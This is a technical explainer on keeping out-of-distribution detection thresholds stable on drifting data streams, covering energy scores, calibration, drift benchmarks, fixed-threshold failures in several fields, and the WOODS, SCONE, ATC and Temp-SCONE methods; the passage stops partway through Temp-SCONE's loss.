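# Keeping out-of-distribution detection thresholds stable on a drifting data stream: temporal regularisation and its limits

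## Scores, thresholds and data that arrive in time periods

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that a machine-learning model was not trained to handle, so that a system can set them aside. A classifier trained to label only cats, dogs and horses will give a photograph of an elephant one of those three labels, because it has no others. A detector running alongside the classifier gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. Inputs that score above the threshold count as in-distribution (ID), meaning that they resemble the data the model should handle, and the system uses the classifier's answer. Inputs that score below it go to a person or get no answer.

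A threshold is easy to pick while the data stay the same, but cameras, products and fashions change. Engineers retrain the model to keep up, and the scores shift while the threshold stays fixed. One proposed remedy is temporal regularisation, which adds a training penalty for changes in the detector's behaviour between one time period and the next. Most of the evidence for it comes from two methods, *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) and *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026). Both build on older ideas that can be explained with an ordinary image classifier.

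### From the network's outputs to a score

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class. Suppose a clear photograph of a cat yields logits of 9 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which gives "cat" a probability of about 0.999.

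That largest probability is a usable score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, called it the maximum softmax probability and found that it tends to be lower for foreign inputs in image, text and speech tasks. But the value by itself is misleading. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

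Part of the trouble is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Let the elephant photograph produce logits of 4, −3 and −4. Every one of them is five lower than for the cat, but the gaps are the same, so the maximum softmax probability is again 0.999. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, the energy:

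E(x) = −log Σ exp(logits)

The cat's energy is about −9.0 and the elephant's about −4.0. Liu and colleagues give a real example of the same pattern, from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. An image from that set and an image of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Low energy points to in-distribution data because the usual classification loss pushes down the energy of the training examples. Scores conventionally run the other way, with higher meaning more familiar, so Liu and colleagues use −E(x), which gives the cat 9.0 and the elephant 4.0. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) leave the sign unchanged in their method SCONE, the direct ancestor of Temp-SCONE, and treat positive energy as the mark of an unknown input. Naiknaware and colleagues define a detector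 that accepts high values, but give the energy with its original sign as an example score. Taken literally, that rule would rank the elephant above the cat. Their training algorithm, however, computes the log-sum without the minus sign, which fits the rule.

### Setting the threshold and counting mistakes

Calibration means choosing the threshold from scores on data known to be in-distribution. For 1,000 photographs of cats, dogs and horses that the network did not train on, a threshold at the 5th percentile of −E(x) leaves 50 scores below it and 950 above. If that threshold is 5.2, the cat at 9.0 passes and the elephant at 4.0 does not.

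The procedure needs no foreign images, which is convenient because nobody can list in advance everything a deployed system might meet. Without them, however, it can fix only one of the two error rates. It rejects five per cent of familiar photographs by construction, but the number of elephants it accepts depends on separation, meaning how little the two groups of scores overlap. Naiknaware and Sekeh set the threshold this way, at a percentile of the scores on the first period's training data, and then keep it fixed for every later period.

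To see what the standard measures count, imagine a test with 200 familiar photographs and 100 photographs of unknown animals.

Coverage is the share of familiar photographs that score above the threshold. If 188 of the 200 do, coverage is 94%. A false positive is an unknown input that the detector accepts, because in-distribution inputs are the positive class in this literature, as Bai and colleagues state. If 30 of the 100 unknown animals pass, the false positive rate is 30%. Readers who think of the detector as an alarm will expect the term to mean the opposite, a familiar input wrongly rejected.

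FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution test data. In the example, the evaluator lowers the calibrated threshold slightly until 190 of the 200 familiar photographs pass, then counts how many of the 100 unknown animals pass. If 34 do, FPR95 is 34%. Because this threshold is set using the test data, it may differ from the one used by a system in operation.

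AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it as the probability that a positive example scores higher than a negative one. Suppose three familiar photographs score 9, 7 and 5, and two unknown ones score 6 and 2. The familiar photograph scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 5 against 6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scoring gives 50% on average.

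FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently because FPR95 measures a single point on the trade-off between the two kinds of error, while AUROC averages over all points. When Liu and colleagues replaced maximum softmax probability with energy on the same CIFAR-10 network, using images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution data, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59% but AUROC worsened slightly from 91.89% to 90.96%.

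### New classes and new appearances

An input can differ from the training data in two ways, which Bai and colleagues illustrate with a driving system trained on cars in sunny weather. A deer on the road is a semantic shift because it belongs to a class absent from the training data, so any label the classifier gives it will be wrong. A car in the snow is a covariate shift because the image looks different but "car" is still the correct label, which the classifier may well predict. A good detector rejects the deer but accepts the snowy car, since rejecting it would discard correct predictions whenever the weather changed.

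Bai and colleagues use "OOD accuracy" to mean accuracy on covariate-shifted images of known classes, which the detector should accept. "OOD" on its own refers more narrowly to inputs of unknown classes, which the detector should reject.

Getting both responses right is harder than it sounds, especially when the system learns from unlabelled data that it collects while running. Bai and colleagues call this wild data and describe it as a mixture:

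P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

Here π_c is the share of covariate-shifted inputs and π_s the share from unknown classes. The inputs have no labels showing which part of the mixture they came from. An earlier method, WOODS, trains a detector to reject as much of the mixture as possible while still accepting nearly all of the labelled familiar data. The easiest way to do this is to draw the boundary tightly around the labelled data, which leaves the covariate-shifted inputs outside.

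Bai and colleagues tested WOODS on handwritten digits, with a mixture in which 30% of the images were corrupted digits and 40% were clothing. WOODS detected the clothing almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0.194%. Its accuracy was 97.88% on clean digits but only 88.10% on corrupted digits, a gap that FPR95 does not measure.

### The stream

In a stream, all of this repeats over successive time periods. Each period brings labelled photographs of the known classes and, in some methods, an unlabelled wild mixture. The model updates on this data and is then tested, and the next period starts from the updated model.

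Naiknaware and colleagues follow this pattern, first training a classifier on the first period's labelled data and then taking the same model through the periods in order, using labelled data and a wild mixture each time. They test on three sets of images: clean photographs of the known classes, similar photographs with noise or blur added, and pictures from an unrelated dataset that stand in for unknown classes. They measure accuracy on each of the first two sets and compute FPR95 from the first and third. Naiknaware and Sekeh train on labelled photographs of known classes and corrupted copies of them, without examples of unknown classes.

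The list of known classes stays the same, and only their appearance changes. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, call this domain-incremental learning. In class-incremental learning, new classes join the list over time, so the detector may later need to accept inputs that it should reject now. Gupta and colleagues also point out that learning new data can substantially alter the internal representations on which detectors rely, which is one way a threshold set in the first period can stop fitting.

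Measured accuracy can depend on which period the test data come from. A deployed model always receives data from later than its training data, but a common practice is to split each period's data at random and test on the part held back. In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) compared same-period and next-period testing on a decade of web photographs. One of their networks averaged 77.8% accuracy on held-back photographs from the period it had just learned and 75.7% on photographs from the following period. They recommend routinely testing on the next period. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) record both the average and the worst accuracy over the next several periods in their stream evaluation.

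Drift can be gradual or abrupt. Under gradual drift, each period resembles the one before, so the last period's model is a sensible starting point and its detection behaviour a sensible reference. An abrupt change removes that resemblance. Naiknaware and colleagues made their abrupt stream by putting four image datasets in a row: CIFAR-10, Imagenette, CINIC-10 and STL-10. A penalty on change between periods makes most sense when drift is gradual, so the meaning of a good result depends largely on the benchmark's kind of drift.

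### Three benchmarks

CLEAR is the closest of the three to natural gradual drift. Lin and colleagues took 7.8 million photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, sorted them by upload date, and cut the sequence into 11 equal blocks of about 700,000, which do not follow calendar years. The earliest block has no labels and is used only for pre-training. Each of the other ten has 300 labelled images for each of 11 classes: computer, camera, bus, sweater, dress, racing, hockey, cosplay, baseball, soccer and a background class. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses a later version with 100 classes, also in ten parts, which it describes as one per year.

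The drift in CLEAR is mild. A classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on the first labelled period, using features from the pre-training, fell from 90% accuracy on that period to 82% on the tenth. They also found that GDumb, which trains a new network from scratch in each period, reached 66.0%, while a method that kept updating one network and replayed some old examples reached 77.3%. They take this as a sign that the data change smoothly enough for earlier learning to stay useful.

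Lin and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, to find candidate images for CLEAR. They kept the 0.1% of each block that CLIP rated closest to a class description, and human workers then removed the mistakes, roughly 20% of the total. The remaining photographs are ones that CLIP had already rated as typical, which probably makes CLEAR somewhat easier for detectors built on CLIP, such as T-QPM.

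Yearbook began as a resource for historians. *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015) collected 37,921 front-facing portraits of American high-school students from 1905 to 2013, converted them to greyscale and used them to trace hairstyles, glasses and the spread of smiling for the camera. It defined no stream of time periods, but Yao and colleagues later turned the collection into a test of drift. They dropped the sparse years before 1930, kept 37,189 images, and set the task of classifying each student's gender. In their fixed split, a model trains on portraits up to 1970 and is tested on later ones, which they label "out-of-distribution" although the two classes never change. *Drift Happens* (2026) reproduces the main pattern, in which accuracy falls further as the gap between training and test years grows.

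Experimenters choose how many periods to divide Yearbook into. Yao and colleagues treat each year as a period in their stream evaluation, while *Seq-to-Final* (2024) uses eight periods of about a decade each. Naiknaware and colleagues use seven and describe each as having 11 balanced classes. Neither the original collection nor Wild-Time's two-class task has 11 classes, so Naiknaware and colleagues' accuracies on Yearbook are not comparable with Wild-Time's.

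The periods in *CORe50* (Lomonaco and Maltoni, 2017) are recording sessions. Lomonaco and Maltoni filmed 50 household objects from 10 categories, such as cups, scissors and mobile phones, in 11 sessions, 8 indoors and 3 outdoors. In each session, an operator held and turned each object for 15 seconds, which gave about 300 frames per object. Three sessions are for testing, and the other eight can arrive one at a time, each with the same 50 objects against a new background and in new light. Lomonaco and Maltoni shuffle the order of the training sessions and average results over ten runs, so the sequence has no consistent direction of change. The covariate shift between sessions is sudden, and Lin and colleagues list CORe50 among the benchmarks whose changes are artificial and abrupt.

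## How a fixed threshold goes wrong

A threshold that fits the first period can fail later for two reasons. The world changes, so the model receives inputs that look different, and engineers retrain the model, so it gives different scores to the same inputs. When the model is retrained regularly, both changes happen at once, although a formal analysis can attribute part of the added error to each.

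When the scores of familiar and unknown inputs rise or fall together, a fixed threshold ends up in the wrong place, and recalibration corrects it. But if the two groups of scores start to overlap more, no threshold can restore the earlier error rates. Either problem can come from a change in the incoming data or from retraining the model.

### A worked example

Suppose that in-distribution scores are normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and that OOD scores are normally distributed with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. A threshold at the 5th percentile of the in-distribution scores is then 10 − 1.645 × 2 = 6.71. This is (6.71 − 4) / 2 = 1.355 standard deviations above the OOD mean, so about 8.8% of OOD inputs pass the threshold. The table shows what happens when the means move and the standard deviations stay the same.

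| Change in mean scores | Familiar inputs rejected at 6.71 | False positives at 6.71 | Recalibrated threshold | False positives after recalibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 8.8% | 6.71 | 8.8% | 98.3% |
| Both rise by 2 | 0.4% | 36% | 8.71 | 8.8% | 98.3% |
| Both fall by 2 | 26% | 0.9% | 4.71 | 8.8% | 98.3% |
| Only the in-distribution mean falls by 2 | 26% | 8.8% | 4.71 | 36% | 92.1% |

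When both means rise by 2, the old threshold accepts about 36% of unknown inputs, four times as many as before. An operator who watched only the familiar inputs would think the detector had improved, because it now rejects almost none of them. FPR95 and AUROC do not change, because neither uses the deployed threshold. Raising the threshold by 2 restores the original error rates exactly.

When only the in-distribution mean falls, the old threshold rejects about 26% of in-distribution inputs. Recalibrating to accept 95% of them lowers the threshold to 4.71, which also accepts about 36% of out-of-distribution inputs. A compromise threshold of 6.0 makes both error rates about 16%. Before the drift, a threshold halfway between the two means kept both below 7%.

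The last two rows of the table are identical in every measurement that uses only familiar data. In both, the detector rejects 26% of familiar inputs and calibration gives a new threshold of 4.71. With that threshold, the detector accepts 8.8% of unknown inputs in one case and 36% in the other. Calibration data from known classes can therefore show that a threshold needs to move, but checking whether the move solved the problem requires examples of unknown inputs.

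### How retraining moves scores on unchanged data

Retraining can produce all of these changes even if every photograph stays the same. The simplest case is a change in the overall level of the logits. Adding 2 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities, the predicted labels and the usual classification loss unchanged, but raises the energy score −E(x) by 2 for every input. Because the loss does not change, training does little to keep that level steady from one period to the next.

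The scale of the logits can change too. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, it can still reduce the loss by making its logits larger, so further training tends to increase their scale. The cat and elephant photographs from earlier had energy scores of 9.0 and 4.0, with a threshold of 5.2. If retraining multiplies every logit by 1.5, the cat scores 13.5 and the elephant 6.0. The classifier still gives both photographs the same labels, but the elephant now passes the threshold. Recalibration fixes this because the scores of familiar photographs also increase, which would move the threshold to roughly 7.8.

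Forgetting is harder to repair. When a network trains on a new period, it can overwrite features needed for earlier ones. Familiar inputs that resemble the earlier periods then produce weaker logits, while the scores of unknown inputs may hardly move (last row of the table). Updates also cause a mismatch in detectors that store information about the network's internal features. The Mahalanobis detector, for instance, measures how far an input lies from the centre of each known class, and after an update the stored centres no longer match the features the network produces.

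New classes also change the scores. Suppose the network learns a fourth class, lynx, and gives the cat photograph a logit of 8 for it, while the other three logits stay at 9, 2 and 1. The maximum softmax probability drops from 0.999 to 0.73 because softmax now divides most of the probability between cat and lynx. The energy score rises slightly, from 9.0 to 9.3, because the sum has another large term. A fixed threshold of 0.9 on the softmax score would now reject the photograph, even though the network still labels it correctly.

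Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, tested novelty detection as a network learns more classes. They used SHELS, an existing method that sets each class's threshold one standard deviation below its mean score. The network started with five of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and learned the others one at a time. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez recomputed the means and standard deviations after each addition, because each new digit changes the scores of the old ones. The share of known digits that the system accepted and labelled correctly still fell, from 84.9% with five known digits to 57.7% with nine. The share of unknown digits it detected fell from 97.4% to 22.7%.

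They also tried choosing the number of standard deviations by looking ahead at the next digit, which no deployed system could do. With nine known digits, accuracy was then 62.3% on known digits and 31.7% on unknown ones, so a badly placed threshold explains only a small part of the decline. The detection rates for unknown digits vary widely between runs, and once nine digits are known, only one is left to test as unknown. Accuracy on known digits falls more steadily, but the fall includes both digits given the wrong label and digits wrongly rejected as unknown.

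### Separation in continual learning

In their December 2025 benchmark, Gupta and colleagues tested more broadly how updates affect separation. They divided CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, into 5, 10 or 20 tasks with equal numbers of classes, and trained a ResNet-32, a small image network, on the tasks in order. After each task, they counted the classes learned so far as in-distribution and the classes still to come as OOD. They averaged AUROC and FPR95 over the tasks and repeated each experiment with three class orders.

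They paired 15 continual-learning methods with 14 detectors, for 210 combinations. They then combined six of the continual-learning methods with each of three training techniques meant to improve OOD detection, and paired the 18 results with the same 14 detectors for another 252.

They also trained a "cumulative" network on all the data seen so far, which largely avoids forgetting. The table compares it with three methods that learn mainly from the newest task. Replay keeps 2,000 old images and mixes them into later training. LwF (Learning without Forgetting) penalises the network when its outputs differ from those of its previous version. DynamicER adds new parts to the network for each task. The AUROC figures use maximum softmax probability as the score, without any of the extra training techniques.

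| Method | AUROC, 5 tasks | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks | Average accuracy, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Replay | 67.2% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 54.4% |
| LwF | 65.4% | 61.3% | 56.7% | 45.6% |
| DynamicER | 63.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

The cumulative network's AUROC stays near 74% however many tasks there are. The other three networks start lower, and their AUROC falls further as the number of updates grows. With 20 tasks, DynamicER is not far above the 50% expected from random scoring. The test is the same for all four, so the gap comes from how the networks learn, not from harder images.

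Accuracy is a poor guide to this loss. DynamicER classifies better than Replay and LwF but has the lowest AUROC of the three at every number of tasks. LwF's penalty on changed outputs resembles temporal regularisation, but it did not preserve separation here. The comparison is loose, though, because LwF has to change its outputs to add new classes, whereas Temp-SCONE and T-QPM work with a fixed list of classes.

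The simple detectors that read the network's outputs (maximum softmax probability, largest logit, energy and entropy) did best across most continual-learning methods. The Mahalanobis detector and OpenMax, which also relies on stored class statistics, scored much lower in almost every combination. But a detector's performance can depend heavily on the continual-learning method it is paired with. With iCaRL, which classifies images by their distance from class averages, the Mahalanobis detector beat its own result on the cumulative network by 12%.

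Training can recover some of the separation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores, which moving the threshold cannot do. One of the three added techniques, Outlier Exposure, trains the network to give low confidence on a large set of unrelated images. With 10 tasks, it raised Replay's AUROC from 64.8% to 71.7% and lowered average accuracy by only 0.3 points. But it cut iCaRL's accuracy from 57.7% to 24.9% and also lowered its AUROC.

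After every task, Gupta and colleagues refitted the detectors that need calibration. They did not carry a threshold from the first task through to the last, so their results measure only lost separation. Any shift in the overall level of the scores would also have affected a fixed threshold.

### Fixed thresholds on real streams

Few studies directly measure how a fixed threshold performs on a real stream. Most report AUROC or FPR95, or track the classifier's accuracy instead of the detector's errors. In a typical example, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, used a threshold chosen on validation data to decide when a model of weld quality needed retraining. The threshold indicated that an update was needed at 17 of 53 production steps. They tracked the quality predictions over those steps but not the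 detector's error rates. The best measurements come from fields where the detector looks for faults, unusual events or likely mistakes rather than images of unknown classes.

The clearest example comes from *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* by Tveten and Stakkeland (2024), who used 162 years of combined measurements from 45 electric motors on 15 ships. For each motor, they trained a model to predict the temperature of the windings from power, speed, torque and cooling. Their detector adds up how far the measured temperature exceeds the prediction over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Here a high score indicates a fault, so a false alarm corresponds to rejecting a familiar input. They set the threshold to allow five false alarms across all ships in the validation data.

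Maintenance work then changed the cooling on several ships. In one motor, the measured temperatures settled about 7 degrees below the predictions. To see how this drift affected the detector, Tveten and Stakkeland inserted 1,000 simulated overheating faults into the test data and ran the detector three times: with the drift removed, with the real downward drift, and with the drift reversed so that temperatures rose. They used the same model and threshold in all three runs.

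| Drift in temperature | False alarms | Missed faults out of 1,000 | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 66 | 73 minutes |
| Upward (real drift reversed) | 189 | 58 | 65 minutes |
| Downward (real drift) | 4 | 68 | 82 minutes |

Upward drift multiplied false alarms by more than 14. The damage from downward drift was less visible. False alarms fell, but a typical fault took nine minutes longer to detect, and in these simulations a motor fails roughly two hours after a fault begins.

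Tveten and Stakkeland fixed most of this without retraining the model. They subtracted a running estimate of the offset from the temperature differences, which reduced false alarms to four in all three runs and the median detection time to 72 or 73 minutes. The success of this single subtraction suggests that the scores had mostly moved together. The one drawback was that after upward drift the corrected detector missed 95 faults instead of 58, probably because the extra heat had helped push faults over the threshold. The faults and the upward drift are artificial, but the temperature records and the downward drift are real.

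The same problem occurs faster in particle physics. Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, studied a detector that selects unusual proton collisions to record, using data from a single Large Hadron Collider run of 16 hours and 28 minutes. Initially, one event in 400 passes the threshold. As the run goes on, the beams lose protons and fewer collisions overlap, so the scores drift down and fewer and fewer events pass the fixed threshold. The scores drift even though the detector receives the number of overlapping collisions as an input.

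Emami and colleagues compared the fixed threshold with one that a simple controller adjusts every 20,000 events, or about every 12 minutes. The controller kept the recording rate steady. In tests of this detector and a simpler one based on total energy, adjusted thresholds captured up to 25% more of the simulated signal events over the whole run than fixed ones did. Here too, adjusting the threshold recovered much of the loss caused by drift.

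*Transcending Transcend* (2020) provides a longer record, from a system that classifies Android apps as malware or harmless and rejects predictions that look unreliable. The researchers trained the classifier and set its rejection thresholds on apps from 2014, then left both unchanged for the next 48 months. During calibration, they had limited rejections to 15%, or about 20 apps a day. Rejections started close to that level and rose slowly each year, averaging 26.45 a day over the four years.

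Those extra rejections were mostly correct. New malware looked less and less like the malware of 2014, and the classifier's accuracy collapsed within a year. In two of the three versions that the researchers tested, the classifier would have labelled every rejected piece of malware as harmless. Without labels, a rising rejection rate at a fixed threshold doesn't show whether the detector is rejecting good predictions, as with the car in the snow, or correctly rejecting bad ones because the classifier has started to fail.

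In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) studied classifiers that do get regular updates. They ran ten Android malware classifiers from July 2022 to December 2024, retraining them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. At the start of each month they also reset the rejection threshold using unlabelled scores from the previous six months, aiming to send 400 apps a month to human analysts. Resetting the threshold came closer to the target than freezing it did, but the 16 scoring methods they compared still sent between 8.9% and 23.6% of apps to the analysts on average, against a target of 11.7%.

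The choice of score mattered as much as the choice of classifier. One classifier, CADE, rejected 12.7% of apps when the score was distance from the known classes and 23.6% when it was maximum softmax probability, although its predictions were the same in both cases.

Herzog and colleagues also found that uncertainty scores became worse at separating the classifiers' mistakes from their correct predictions. They measured this with an AUROC for errors, which is how often a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. It declined for 13 of the 16 scoring methods, and one fell from 0.62 in the first six months to 0.48 in the last six, slightly worse than chance. The scores could get worse even when predictions improved. On another set of Android apps, with 50 new labels a month, the F1 score of a classifier called DeepDrebin, a combined measure of missed malware and false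 alarms, improved by 1.81 points a month, while its AUROC for errors fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

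## Penalising changes in confidence between periods: the Temp-SCONE method

Temp-SCONE is meant to keep a model's confidence steady while engineers retrain it on each new period. Naiknaware and colleagues presented it at the NeurIPS 2025 workshop "Reliable ML from Unreliable Data". Temp-SCONE trains the model as SCONE does, but adds a penalty when average confidence has changed since the previous period. SCONE is a small change to WOODS, so most of Temp-SCONE comes from these two older methods.

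### WOODS: learning from an unlabelled mixture

Some methods train a detector on a ready-made collection of images meant to fall outside the known classes. In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) point out that this collection may not resemble the unknown inputs that the system will meet, and that somebody has to remove any images that belong to known classes. Their method, WOODS, instead uses wild data, which a deployed classifier gathers with almost no extra effort. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant diseases, calls this the most realistic data assumption among the methods it covers.

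A detector can learn from unlabelled wild data by accepting as little of it as possible while still accepting most familiar inputs. Suppose that 10% of the mixture comes from unknown classes, and that the detector must accept at least 95% of familiar inputs. Accepted familiar inputs then make up at least 85.5% of the mixture (0.9 × 95%), and accepted unknown inputs add between 0% and 10%. Once the detector is rejecting as many familiar inputs as it is allowed to, it can accept less of the mixture only by rejecting more unknown inputs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes, showing that the gap between the learned detector and the best possible one shrinks as the data grow, although their bound on the gap loosens as unknown inputs become rarer.

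Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested WOODS with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and unknown images as a tenth of the wild data. Its average FPR95 over five sets of unknown images was 11.5%, while the best detector trained without wild data averaged 59.6%. Classification accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.8%. However, the method still relied on some labelled outliers for validation.

In that experiment, the unknown images in the mixture came from the same source as those in the test. Another experiment used assorted random images in the mixture and the same five test sets as before. Unknown images still made up a tenth of the mixture, and average FPR95 was 54.3%. Training also ran for 50 passes through the data instead of 100, but most of the difference probably comes from the mismatch between the unknown images in the mixture and those in the test. This is a concern for any stream in which both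 the unknown and the familiar inputs change between periods.

### SCONE's energy margin

WOODS makes no allowance for covariate-shifted inputs such as the car in the snow, so Bai and colleagues designed SCONE to leave room for them. Its objective, with E(x) as the energy in its original sign (low for familiar inputs), is:

minimise the share of wild inputs with E(x) ≤ 0

subject to:

- the share of labelled inputs with E(x) ≥ η is at most α
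- the share of labelled inputs that the classifier gets wrong is at most τ

The detector rejects an input when its energy is above zero, so the first line makes it reject as much of the wild mixture as possible. The first constraint keeps most of the labelled data well below zero. The margin η is a negative number such as −10, and α is 0.05, so at least 95% of labelled inputs must have an energy below −10. The second constraint keeps the classifier accurate. In practice, Bai and colleagues limit the classification loss to twice that of the network they started from. Setting η to zero turns SCONE back into WOODS.

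The margin applies only to labelled, familiar inputs, but it also helps the network accept the snowy car. The network lowers the energy of a clear photograph of a car by raising the photograph's logits. If the network's outputs change smoothly, the logits of similar inputs, which should include the snowy car, also rise. The first line of the objective still pushes the snowy car towards rejection, because the car is in the mixture, but training minimises that line only as far as the margin allows.

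Bai and colleagues make this precise for two classes. They assume that each covariate-shifted input lies within a distance δ of a familiar input of the same class, as measured in the network's internal features. They also assume that the difference between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance. If every familiar input has the right label and an energy below η, then every covariate-shifted input also gets the right label, provided that

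η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

With L = 2 and δ = 3, for example, the margin has to be below about −3.7. The result also guarantees that the detector will accept the shifted inputs, but this guarantee is trivial. The proof sets the two logits to exact opposites, such as 5 and −5, and the energy of such a pair is never above −log 2, so a detector with its boundary at zero would accept every input, including the deer.

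The practical evidence is better. Bai and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 together with a mixture of images, of which half were noisy CIFAR-10 images and a tenth were pictures of house numbers. They varied the margin.

| Margin η | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 94.9% | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| −2 | 95.0% | 58.5% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 94.7% | 84.7% | 10.9% |
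| −20 | 94.8% | 84.6% | 19.0% |

An ordinary classifier that had never seen the mixture scored 75.1% on the noisy images, so WOODS greatly reduced accuracy on them. A margin of −10 raised accuracy above 75.1%, but false positives rose fivefold. Going from −10 to −20 gave no further gain in accuracy and nearly doubled false positives. The same trade-off appeared on ImageNet-100, a larger set of photographs, where SCONE had higher accuracy on noisy images than WOODS (65.3% against 44.5%) but also a higher FPR95 (27.1% against 10.5%).

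The results of changing the mixture support Bai and colleagues' explanation. When the mixture contained no noisy images, WOODS and SCONE both scored about 76.5% on noisy test images. When half the images in it were noisy, WOODS, which tries to reject those images, dropped to 52.8%, while SCONE rose to 84.7%.

These accuracy figures count the classifier's label for every noisy image, whether or not the detector would have accepted it, so they are only indirect evidence that the detector accepts noisy images. Bai and colleagues' energy plots also suggest that it does. With the margin, the energies of clean images move from around −5 to around −16, and the energies of noisy images lie closer to them than under WOODS.

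SCONE may also limit how far the overall level of the logits drifts during retraining. Unlike the ordinary classification loss, its objective includes two fixed energies, zero and η, so a change in level can affect it. Retraining with the same objective each period pulls the boundary back towards the same place. The scores of familiar inputs can still move considerably, since −16 and −12 both satisfy a margin of −10. Bai and colleagues do not test the boundary at zero, because FPR95 uses a new threshold chosen on the test data.

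A network cannot learn directly from the shares in this objective because an input's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary and is flat everywhere else, leaving no slope for training to follow. WOODS and SCONE both replace the jump with a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. They turn the constraints into penalties with the augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts each penalty's weight during training. If a constraint is still broken by more than 0.05 after a pass through the data, WOODS multiplies one of its weights by 1.1 or 1.5.

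### Estimating error from confidence

The part that Temp-SCONE adds to SCONE comes from a different problem. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, wanted to estimate how often a classifier is wrong on new data that nobody has labelled. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), has two steps:

1. On labelled data, choose a cut-off t so that the share of inputs with confidence below t equals the classifier's error rate.
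2. On the new data, count the share of inputs with confidence below t. This is the estimated error rate.

Say a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 held-back photographs wrong. The method sets the cut-off so that 80 of the 1,000 have confidence below it. These need not be the 80 that the classifier got wrong, because only the totals have to match. If 140 of the next 1,000 unlabelled photographs fall below the cut-off, the estimated error rate is 14%. Garg and colleagues measure confidence by either the maximum softmax probability or the negative entropy, which is high when most of the probability is on a few classes.

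Average confidence (AC) is simpler and uses no cut-off. It estimates accuracy as the mean of the maximum softmax probability over all inputs, so a mean of 0.86 gives an estimated accuracy of 86%. This works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the new data, and it often does not.

Garg and colleagues compared AC and ATC after rescaling each network's logits to fit its confidence to its accuracy on the original data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AC's estimates of accuracy were off by 11.9 percentage points on average, and ATC's, using the same kind of confidence, by 4.3. On ImageNet with natural changes in the photographs, the errors were 6.0 points for AC and 2.2 for ATC. Both methods did much worse when familiar classes contained subtypes that the network had never seen. In one such test, on classes of living things, AC was off by 26.1 points and ATC by 14.5.

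Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every change in the data. The same unlabelled photographs can be consistent with different correct labels, so any estimate depends on assumptions about what has changed.

In their experiments, ATC is only used to measure a fixed classifier, whereas Temp-SCONE includes ATC in the training loss of a classifier that is still changing. Training can then keep ATC steady by adjusting the network's confidence, for instance by making all its logits a little larger, without making it classify any more photographs correctly. A steady ATC is therefore weaker evidence of steady accuracy after this training than it would be for a fixed classifier.

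### Adding the time periods

Temp-SCONE starts from SCONE's objective and adds a third constraint:

|ATC(t) − ATC(t−1)| ≤ ε

ATC(t) is the value in period t, and ε is the largest change allowed from one period to the next. If ε is 0.05 and the previous value was 0.10, the new value must lie between 0.05 and 0.15.

ATC is a count, so it has the same jumps as SCONE's shares and needs a smooth replacement before a network can learn from it. Naiknaware and Sekeh write one out for their later method, T-QPM. For each input they calculate

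sigmoid((δ − S(x)) / κ)

and then take the average. S(x) is the score, δ the cut-off and κ a small number that sets how sharp the change is. With a cut-off of 0.7 and κ at 0.05, an input scoring 0.9 counts as 0.02 and one scoring 0.65 as 0.73. An input exactly at the cut-off counts as a half. AC does not need this step, because an average of probabilities is already smooth. Naiknaware and colleagues tested a version of Temp-SCONE with each measure.

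During training, the constraint becomes a penalty. The algorithm stores two values from the previous period, one for familiar images and one for corrupted images of the same classes. It then computes the same two values with the current model and data. Write m for whichever measure is in use, ATC or AC. The algorithm compares the old and new values like this:

d_id = max(0, m_id(t−1) − m_id(t))

d_cov = max(0, m_cov(t) − m_cov(t−1))

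So d_id is positive only when the value for familiar images falls, and d_cov is positive only when the value for corrupted images rises. The total loss is

L = L_SCONE + w × (d_id + d_cov)

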